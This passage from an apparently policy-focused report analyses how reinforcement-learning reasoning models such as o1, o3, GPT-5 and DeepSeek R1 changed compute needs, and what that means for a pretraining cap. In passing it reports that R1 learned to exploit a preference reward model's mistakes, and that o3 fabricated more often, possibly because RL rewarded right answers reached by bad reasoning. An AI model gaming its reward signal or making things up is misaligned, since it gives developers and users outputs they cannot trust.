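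Extra attempts can raise a score far more when only the best one counts. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with additional programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get, it scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. But few customers can have 10,000 answers checked, so results like this exaggerate how useful a model is in ordinary work.

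The December preview of o3 had a similar problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that it used about a hundred times as much compute as the released version on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and thinks it was too expensive to sell.

### How far the scores rose

OpenAI's own results give a fairly consistent picture of the gains from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Scores are percentages. For Codeforces, a competitive programming site, the score is the percentage of human competitors the model outperformed.

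| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 74.4 | 98.4 (2025 exam, with Python) | 94.6 (2025 exam) |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 50.6 | 77.3 | – | 88.4 (GPT-5 pro) |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 69.1 | 78.2 | – | 84.2 |
| Codeforces | 11 | 89 | over 99 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7 | – | about 70 (preview) | 74.9 |

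The GPT-5 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), and o3's Codeforces result comes from Buntz's *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors* (2025). In the AIME row, o3 could run Python code and GPT-5 could not, so o3's higher score does not show that it is better at math. GPT-5 pro is a version that reasons for longer, which gives GPT-5 a slight advantage on GPQA.

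Even with those reservations, the rise is very large for models that may share a base, though it is uneven across tasks. Between GPT-4o and o1, the AIME score rose by 65 points, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with less room to improve, rose from 88.0 to 90.8. People who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* contrasts o1's competition results with its modest scores on ARC-AGI. RL helped most where a program could check the answer, as one would expect from how it works.

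o3 also made things up more often. Patel and AJ suspect that RL was responsible, because it rewarded correct final answers even when the reasoning behind them was bad. If that had been an unavoidable cost of heavy RL on an old base, the approach would soon have run into trouble. But OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made about six times fewer factual errors than o3 on open-ended questions, so further work on the same kind of model evidently fixed much of the problem.

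Over a longer period, the improvement looks similar to what larger base models used to bring. The testing organisation METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take humans. Epoch AI calculates that this length rose 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The 25-fold rise includes the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which involved new pretraining, so post-training can't account for all of it.

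### A tenfold saving and how fast it ran out

In an illustration by Epoch AI, reasoning methods cut the cost of pretraining from $200 million to $20 million, a compute-equivalent gain of ten when only pretraining is counted. With post-training included, the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million, or by a factor of about nine.

An OpenAI employee quoted in *o4* called o1 "almost like a portal to GPT-7 or GPT-8". By OpenAI's naming convention, going from GPT-4 to GPT-7 would take a millionfold increase in compute, which is a hundred thousand times Epoch's figure.

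Some of the difference depends on the test. On the AIME, GPT-4.5 scored 27 points more than GPT-4o with perhaps twelve times the compute, and o1 scored 65 points more. If every twelvefold increase in compute added another 27 points, matching o1 would take a few hundred times GPT-4o's compute. That crude estimate is well above ten and far below a million, but mathematics is one of the subjects where RL works best. On factual knowledge, where GPT-4.5 did well, the gain from RL could easily be equivalent to less than ten times the compute. Epoch's figure is a reasonable middle value, but a company that needs a model to know obscure facts can't count on a gain that large.

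The saving was temporary because developers immediately began spending more on RL. At the tenfold growth every four months that Epoch cites, post-training takes eight months to catch up with a $200 million pretraining run, but only four with the cheaper $20 million base:

| Months | Base | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |
| 4 | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
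| 8 | $20 million | $200 million | $220 million |
| 12 | $20 million | $2 billion | $2.02 billion |

The first tenfold increase in RL less than doubles the total cost, but the third multiplies it by about nine. The developer starts out spending less than the $202 million but passes that figure by the eighth month. Its model should be much better by then, but further progress is no longer cheap. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that RL could not keep growing this fast for much more than another year. Besides money, such growth requires someone to build the problems and practice environments.

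These figures help explain why GPT-5 could use less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still be better at many tasks. They don't explain why OpenAI didn't use the compute it saved for more RL. Epoch attributes this to a lack of time and training material. It cites the slow experiments, the time needed to design good training problems, the pressure from Anthropic, and the fact that some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. Epoch concludes that OpenAI pushed post-training on a smaller model about as far as it could before it had to release something.

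Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. Based on reported projections, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research and training compute, much of it for experiments, rose from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A pretraining cap would have allowed nearly all of that spending, and few entrants could match it.

### Does RL scale badly?

In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that the gains that took little compute were nearly over. He began by noting that training improves a reasoning model in two ways. It makes the model somewhat better at answers of a given length, and it lets the model make good use of much longer answers. Ord found that the second effect was much larger in the first reasoning models, with chains of thought about 30 times as long.

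He then compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots its AIME score against RL compute and the other against inference compute, both with compute on a logarithmic scale. The line for RL is half as steep. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, but increasing RL compute a hundredfold raised it only from about 33 to 66. At that rate, RL alone would need a ten-thousandfold increase to raise the score from 20 to 80. OpenAI's training curve for o3 showed roughly the same slope, with a ten-thousandfold increase raising the score from 26 to 88.

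To get the same improvement, RL compute has to grow by the square of the factor by which inference compute would have to grow. Ten times more RL gives the same improvement as about three times more reasoning, and 10,000 times more RL gives the same improvement as 100 times more reasoning.

Ord extends the rule to pretraining using earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute has about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in inference. A hundredfold increase in pretraining, one step in the GPT series, would then equal a millionfold increase in RL. Developers could ignore this inefficiency while RL added little to the total cost of training. On Ord's illustrative figures, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 raised that total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of the base. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost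 by 5.5. He thought the leading developers were close to that point and might get one more cheap jump in RL.

His conversion also casts doubt on how much of Epoch's saving is real. If a hundredfold increase in training is worth a thousandfold increase in inference, a tenfold increase in training is worth about a 32-fold increase in inference. The first reasoning models wrote chains of thought about 30 times longer, so the longer answers could account for the whole tenfold gain. Developers would then have saved on training but taken on higher costs for every question a customer asked. Both conversions are rough, and the close match may be a coincidence. But if most of the gain comes from longer answers, a pretraining cap would favour companies with enough chips to serve them, regardless of who owns the best base model.

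OpenAI's results are some evidence against the idea that training itself adds little. OpenAI reports that o3 beat o1 at equal cost and speed, and that GPT-5 beat o3 while writing 50 to 80 per cent fewer tokens. The GPT-5 result is compatible with Ord's rule, under which ten times more RL should let a model match its predecessor with about a third as many tokens. But it is not a real test of the rule, because OpenAI has not published how much RL went into GPT-5, and Ord assumes the tenfold increase partly because it fits.

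People who replied to Ord objected that the main evidence that RL spending had caught up with pretraining was an xAI chart with no numbers on it. They also pointed out that his slopes come from one company's early methods and mostly from one mathematics exam, while more recent research suggests that the choice of method and the quality of the problems affect how well RL scales. They added that if the current approach is too expensive, developers have a strong reason to look for a better one. Others answered that nobody can predict when a better method will appear, and that a trend can't be extended on the assumption that one will.

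I think the most serious weakness in Ord's argument is its reliance on a single exam, the AIME, which measures how reliably a model solves a type of problem it could sometimes solve already. Much of what made o3 useful was learning to work with tools, and exam scores capture little of that value. The AI Futures Project had suggested months earlier that training models to carry out long tasks independently was still largely unexplored, so RL might still produce large gains there even after its gains in mathematics had nearly ended. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel were still crediting major improvements to growing RL compute. Ord's point about cost holds whichever exam is used, because each tenfold increase in RL compute eventually becomes a tenfold increase in the whole training budget.

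### How long the old base was enough

OpenAI was at or near the front for about 14 months after it released o1-preview in September 2024. It claimed new records in programming and image understanding for o3 in April 2025, and in mathematics, coding and health for GPT-5 in August. By late November, Patel and colleagues were calling Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the two best models in the world, and Sam Altman had acknowledged "rough vibes" ahead for OpenAI. The company's lead in coding was shorter or never existed, since Epoch describes Anthropic's models as consistently better than OpenAI's at coding even before GPT-5 came out.

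OpenAI did not fall far behind. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that GPT-5.2 had the top score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. Graders rated its output as good as or better than a human expert's 71 per cent of the time. But if GPT-5.2 had a new base, its score isn't evidence of what the older one could do.

How OpenAI's lead ended matters more for judging a cap than exactly how long it lasted. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains by scaling up pretraining. They estimate that Google spent less than 5 per cent as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining it, and still relatively little on post-training Gemini 3. Google therefore overtook OpenAI largely by scaling up pretraining, which a cap would forbid. If a cap had held every company to the level of GPT-4o's base model, OpenAI might have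 stayed ahead for longer, at least against rivals of its own size.

It is harder to say how much of OpenAI's success came from owning that base. The company also had a head start in reasoning, a very large research budget and enough chips to serve long answers to many people. The base was roughly as large as GPT-4's, which was no longer exceptional by the end of 2024. A company that could train or obtain a comparable base for far less money would have had much of what OpenAI was building on.

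## DeepSeek's R1 and the entrants that followed

In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. R1 is the clearest example of an entrant catching up while pretraining was stalled. DeepSeek also published the model's parameters and a detailed account of its training, so outsiders have to guess much less about R1 than about OpenAI's models.

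### The V3 base

DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of V3, which it released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks and uses about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The cost of training depends mainly on the smaller number. DeepSeek cut the cost further by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and by having the chips calculate while they exchanged data.

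According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It used 2.664 million chip-hours, and the remaining training steps added 124,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, puts pretraining compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

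V3 was about as good as GPT-4o, the model OpenAI was probably building on. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined four tests that predate reasoning models into a single score, and V3 got 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. V3 was clearly behind on factual knowledge, though, scoring 24.9 per cent on SimpleQA to GPT-4o's 38.2.

Some of V3's ability may have come indirectly from OpenAI. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says that DeepSeek did not add such text on purpose. It also says that the data ends in July 2024, before o1 existed, so the base model can't have learned from o1's answers.

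### Training R1-Zero with group-relative RL

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the V3 base. DeepSeek skipped the usual step of training the model on examples of good answers, because its researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places.

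The RL method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the reward for one attempt and A is its "advantage". Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek used groups of 16. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0:

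| Problem | Correct attempts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Easy | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A correct attempt at the hard problem is reinforced three times as strongly as a correct attempt at the easy one. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

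GRPO needs less compute than PPO, the method developers commonly used before it. PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out, whereas GRPO uses the group's average score. When DeepSeek compared the two on a small model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is saving compute and tuning effort.

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts at each problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "check" became five to seven times as common, as it learned to go back over its work. But it was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought and followed formatting instructions much less reliably than the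 ordinary version of V3.

### Turning R1-Zero into R1

DeepSeek made R1 from the V3 base by alternating between training on examples and RL. It started with a few thousand worked solutions, many of them R1-Zero's own attempts rewritten to be readable. It then repeated the RL, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model wrote solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained the V3 base on the whole collection. A final round of RL covered both reasoning and general helpfulness. The rewards for helpfulness came from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 steps because longer training on them taught R1 to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

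Guo and colleagues compare the results with those of the December 2024 version of o1. All scores are percentages, and the Codeforces score is again the percentage of human competitors the model outperformed.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
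| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The o1 figures come from OpenAI because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The V3 scores already reflect some reasoning ability that DeepSeek distilled from an R1-series model into the finished V3, so R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6 per cent on the AIME is a better baseline for measuring how much RL added.

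R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems on the 2025 AIME, an exam it could not have seen, while o1 solved 80 per cent. Leaked exam questions therefore can't explain much of R1's success.

RL did not narrow the gap in factual knowledge between DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's. V3 trailed GPT-4o by 13 points on SimpleQA, and R1 trailed o1 by 17. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model, its pretraining advantage persisted in the reasoning models, but only on the kind of test that RL barely affects.

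R1 was also less useful for practical work than its mathematics scores suggest. It could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had applied little RL to software engineering because checking each attempt took so long. Cloutier and colleagues put it 12.1 points behind o1 on their combined score for reasoning models, a gap that DeepSeek closed with an update in May 2025. Their claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work is surely too sweeping. Ordinary users liked the model. A week after its release, it shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini in the style-adjusted rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers.

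### What the stated costs leave out

A revised version of the R1 paper, also published in *Nature*, gives the cost of turning V3 into R1. DeepSeek used 147,000 H800 hours, which cost $294,000 at the same assumed rental rate. R1-Zero accounted for about two-thirds of that. Including V3, the total is about $5.9 million.

That total leaves out most of the research. DeepSeek's report on V3 says its cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. For R1, DeepSeek first tested its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. It also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through possible solutions as game-playing programs do, but gave up on both. The $294,000 figure for R1 excludes all of this work, as well as salaries.

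PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the $5.58 million figure "misleading" for this reason. DeepSeek had stated the exclusion openly, but many people still took the figure for the company's whole budget. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If DeepSeek was similar, the real cost was several times the published figure.

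A legal cap on pretraining compute would apply to the training run itself, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 lawfully if the cap were at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do the same, other companies would have to afford the whole research budget, not just that run.

### How much compute R1 needed

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It estimates 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, but calls this a speculative guess because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. Epoch had earlier estimated 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, so OpenAI may have used two and a half to twelve times as much compute for o1 as DeepSeek used for R1.

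General progress in training methods explains only part of a tenfold saving. V3 came out about seven months after GPT-4o, and even at the fourfold annual improvement that Amodei guesses, the compute needed would fall by a factor of only about 2.2 in that time. DeepSeek's own engineering probably explains much of the rest, as may V3's weaker factual knowledge and the OpenAI answers in its data. Or o1 may have used less compute than Epoch supposes.

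When DeepSeek trained V3 matters more as evidence about a cap than how much it saved. DeepSeek pretrained this new base model during the slowdown, when developers were competing under something like a common limit on compute, and it stayed well below that limit. If a law had limited everyone to GPT-4o's level of compute, DeepSeek could still have trained V3, and then a model several times larger.

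If a freeze had ruled out V3, DeepSeek would have had to build R1 on an older base model. It had one with 230 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues say that RL produced substantial gains on it too, but they don't report that model's scores. So we can't tell from R1 whether an entrant would catch up if it could not train a new base model.

However, a freeze would have stopped DeepSeek only if the limit had been very low. V3 was well below the 10^25 FLOP limit in this report's earlier hypothetical freeze. A regulator who sets the limit based on incumbents' past training runs may leave enough compute for an efficient entrant to match the incumbents.

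### Amodei's account of DeepSeek

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American AI leadership were "greatly overstated". Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his summary that DeepSeek had nearly matched the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for "a good deal less cost".

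Amodei saw this as the normal fall in costs, and his own numbers mostly support that view. According to a passage quoted in the online discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $30 million, then at a fourfold improvement per year, an equally good model should cost between $9 million and $13 million after seven to ten months. DeepSeek's stated $5.6 million is about half that, which is impressive but not a break with the trend.

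Amodei called the moment a "crossover point", because several companies with strong base models could, for the time being, make good reasoning models. DeepSeek's experience supports his claim about the base. Its researchers first tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. RL worked well only when DeepSeek moved to bases with 32 billion parameters or more. However, DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that specialises in mathematics, and the resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own post-trained version. A base far from the frontier can evidently still be strong enough for one subject.

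One participant in the online discussion thought Amodei had paid too little attention to R1-Zero, which ARC Prize considered significantly more important than R1. This is a good objection when considering who gains under a cap, because R1-Zero learned to reason without human-written solutions. An entrant therefore did not need a large collection of expert demonstrations to start, though it still needed a good base model and enough problems with checkable answers.

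Amodei wanted to tighten chip export controls, but Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as his essay, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. If scarcity does encourage invention, a pretraining cap might do so too. But export controls restrict only some developers, while a cap on everyone would give incumbents the same reason to economise, and they might even do it better. Epoch AI points out that testing a new method takes a lot of compute, and that many of the most important ideas, including reasoning models, came from companies that had plenty.

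### How much a weaker base can absorb

DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller models. It trained several open-weight base models, four of them Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, and applied no RL to them. For comparison, it trained another copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL and none of those examples.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
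|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

On AIME, the largest distilled Qwen model scored about nine-tenths as high as R1, and the smallest scored little more than a third as high. Even the smallest did well on easier mathematics, but it did badly on science and programming. The two smallest models' mathematics scores are probably high for their size because DeepSeek started them from versions of Qwen that specialise in the subject.

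Training the student took very little compute. The 800,000 examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them two or three times takes less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3. The distilled model also beat the RL-only model by 26 points on the AIME. A developer with a decent but unexceptional base model could therefore get much closer to the frontier by distilling an existing reasoning model than by trying to produce one itself.

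The RL-only result is evidence against judging a base model by its training compute. Cloutier and colleagues say that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion version saw the same amount, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3's. Yet after RL, the Qwen model scored 47 per cent on the AIME and V3 scored 78. The two runs differed in other ways, and DeepSeek may have tuned its method to its own model. But V3 also has about twenty times as many parameters in total, and its mixture-of-experts design let DeepSeek include them without using them all on every token. A cap on training FLOP would still allow this kind of improvement.

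Epoch AI has estimated how much compute distillation saves. On MATH, the distilled Qwen models matched ordinary models that would have needed several orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, but on GPQA Diamond the saving was only several-fold. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch guesses that the saving is a few-fold and probably less than tenfold. It warns that distilled models may do well mainly on the tests their makers had in mind, and that small models often have less factual knowledge.

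### Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

Another Chinese developer, Alibaba, also followed o1, releasing QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in 2024, before R1 came out. In DeepSeek's tests it scored 50 per cent on the AIME. Alibaba may not count as an entrant, because Cloutier and colleagues judge that its largest Qwen2.5 model was already close to GPT-4o's level.

Moonshot followed with Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu with GLM-4.6, and both companies had their own base models to work from. Kourabi and Patel believe purchased practice environments for RL played a huge part in improving both models. They think Surge, an American company that supplies training data to the leading laboratories, also sells to Moonshot and Zhipu. DeepSeek got many of its tasks more cheaply by extracting 24,667 coding problems from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its later model V3.2.

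These companies' RL budgets seem to have been small. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5 per cent as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and they described most Chinese laboratories as still early in scaling up RL. DeepSeek's stated figures for R1 imply a similar share, 5.5 per cent of V3's pretraining hours. So a year after Amodei predicted that RL spending would soon reduce the number of competitors, at least one major follower's share was still roughly the same as DeepSeek's had been. Google's share was also under 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a low share doesn't prove that a developer is falling behind, but the same share of a smaller pretraining budget provides much less compute for RL.

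Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Some followers may have made up part of this gap by learning from their rivals' models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch thinks MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens that way, more than twenty times what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen.

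Epoch doubts that distillation and copied ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it thinks they can shrink the gap considerably. It also notes that reasoning was an unusually good technique to copy, because it improved efficiency far more than most innovations do. An incumbent can make copying harder by keeping its best model for itself or for selected customers. Under a freeze, an entrant that couldn't pretrain a new base model would then also lack a good model to distill into its old one.

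## How Anthropic, Meta and xAI used their compute

DeepSeek and the other Chinese followers had to be careful with chips. Anthropic, Meta and xAI had far more money and spent it in different ways. Anthropic sold mid-sized models that it trained heavily for programming. Meta and xAI kept scaling up their base models, and xAI then ran RL on a larger scale than any developer had claimed before. Their results give some idea of what other developers missed by pausing this scaling.

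### Anthropic's mid-sized models

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Amodei calls it a mid-sized model and denies a rumour that Anthropic used a larger one to train it. An upgrade, which users nicknamed Claude 3.6, followed in October. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the upgrade raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software, from 33.4 to 49.0 per cent, higher than o1-preview's score. The price and speed stayed the same, so the model probably hadn't grown, though Anthropic did not explain what it had changed.

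Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, can either answer at once or reason first, up to a limit the developer sets. Anthropic wrote in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that it had put somewhat less effort into competition problems and more into the work businesses give to models. OpenAI and DeepSeek had become known for their results on competition problems, which are much easier to check than business work.

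Anthropic launched Claude Code alongside the model, at first as a limited preview. The tool runs in a programmer's command line, where Claude can search a codebase, edit files, run tests and submit the result. Anthropic said that in early testing, Claude Code sometimes finished jobs in one pass that would take a person 45 minutes or more. The company wanted to see how programmers used the tool so it could improve later models. In May, Anthropic opened Claude Code to everyone and released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

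| Model | Release | SWE-bench Verified (%) | With several attempts (%) | Price per million tokens, input/output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 33.4 | – | $3 / $15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 49.0 | – | $3 / $15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62.3 | 70.3 | $3 / $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 72.7 | 80.2 | $3 / $15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 72.5 | 79.4 | $15 / $75 |

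Beebom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI* gives a lower score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than Anthropic's *The best AI for developers*. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* indicates that the higher score came from combining several attempts. Anthropic describes how it does this for the Claude 4 models: the model tries each problem several times, the system discards attempts that break the software's existing tests, and a scoring model picks the best of the rest. This adds seven or eight points, which is more than half as large as the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.

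The benchmark has other weaknesses. Epoch AI finds that the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results, affects scores as much as the model does. It also finds that most of the problems would take a human engineer less than an hour, and that the models' training data may well have included them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the test "Flawed". A gap of two or three points between companies therefore means little, but a rise from 33 to 73 per cent in eleven months is too large for these weaknesses to explain. The scaffold can't explain the last part of the rise, because the Claude 4 models had one tool fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

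Anthropic seems to have got much of this improvement without spending much more on each final training run. Amodei put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic gave the writer Ethan Mollick the same rough figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and told him it was not a 10^26 FLOP model (quoted in Willison 2025). Epoch AI estimates that 3.7 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. If these figures are right, the score nearly doubled between the two models at roughly constant cost. But the cost figures come from Anthropic and leave out spending on experiments, which may have grown a great deal.

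Claude Opus 4 cost five times as much to use as Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests it is a much larger model, but it did no better on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic says that Opus 4 is better in most other areas, particularly on jobs lasting hours. One customer, Rakuten, had it work on software by itself for seven hours. SWE-bench Verified is made up of short repairs and would hardly measure that kind of work, so Opus 4's extra size may have helped more than the table shows.

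Anthropic hadn't given up on scale either. It reportedly had trouble with Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024, but it told Mollick that future models would be much bigger. Kourabi and Patel count it among the companies that gained significantly from larger pretraining runs, though they don't say in which models. Anthropic's progress is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's about how far a company can get on an unchanged base model. It is better evidence that concentrating on one kind of work helps. In January 2025 Amodei thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still far ahead of DeepSeek's V3 in practical programming.

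### Meta's Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models and previewed a much larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) gives Behemoth's size as 288 billion active parameters, nearly eight times as many as V3, so each token of training text took nearly eight times as much computation. Epoch AI estimates that Behemoth's total training compute was more than three times GPT-4's, a level that most leading models of the time did not reach.

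Meta then repeatedly delayed Behemoth and had not released it by the end of autumn. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that RTÉ summarised in May, the company first planned to launch the model at its April developer conference, then moved the launch to June, and then to the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model, and some staff doubted that it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* also mentions growing tension inside the company. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

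The articles all rely on the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, so they count as one report. The complaint resembles the one about GPT-4.5, whose published scores were roughly on trend. The complaint about Behemoth is harder to dismiss, because Epoch AI found that it did not clearly beat rival companies' best models on benchmarks, even though most of those models had used less compute.

That could mean a larger base model no longer helped much, or that Meta had trained this one badly. Nobody outside Meta can tell which. The Decoder's headline suggests another possibility, that Meta was slow to adopt the newer methods. A training run of this size takes months to prepare and run, so Meta had probably committed to much of the plan before it could see how little compute RL needed and how well it worked.

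Meta also used Behemoth to teach its smaller models through distillation. But a teacher model that is not clearly ahead of other companies' models is unlikely to produce smaller models that are. And if Amodei is right about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a company could lead in programming without a teacher model like Behemoth.

### xAI and RL at the scale of pretraining

xAI got better results from scale than Meta did. According to Epoch AI, its Grok 3 of February 2025 was the first model with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that xAI used at least ten times as much compute to pretrain it as for Grok 2, and had 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, twice as many as Meta used for Llama 4. xAI then made a reasoning version with RL, mainly on mathematics and programming.

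For its next model, xAI put its extra compute into RL. *Grok 4* (2025) describes using all of Colossus, the company's 200,000-chip cluster in Memphis, for RL "at pretraining scale". xAI said it had made training six times as efficient and had collected problems with checkable answers in many fields besides mathematics and programming. A month earlier, SemiAnalysis had called developers' spending on RL "generally small".

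xAI's other claims about Grok 4 are hard to reconcile with this one. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the company used ten times as much compute on RL as it had for Grok 3. R&D World quotes Musk as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", and reports a claim by Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, that its RL compute was ten times that of any rival model.

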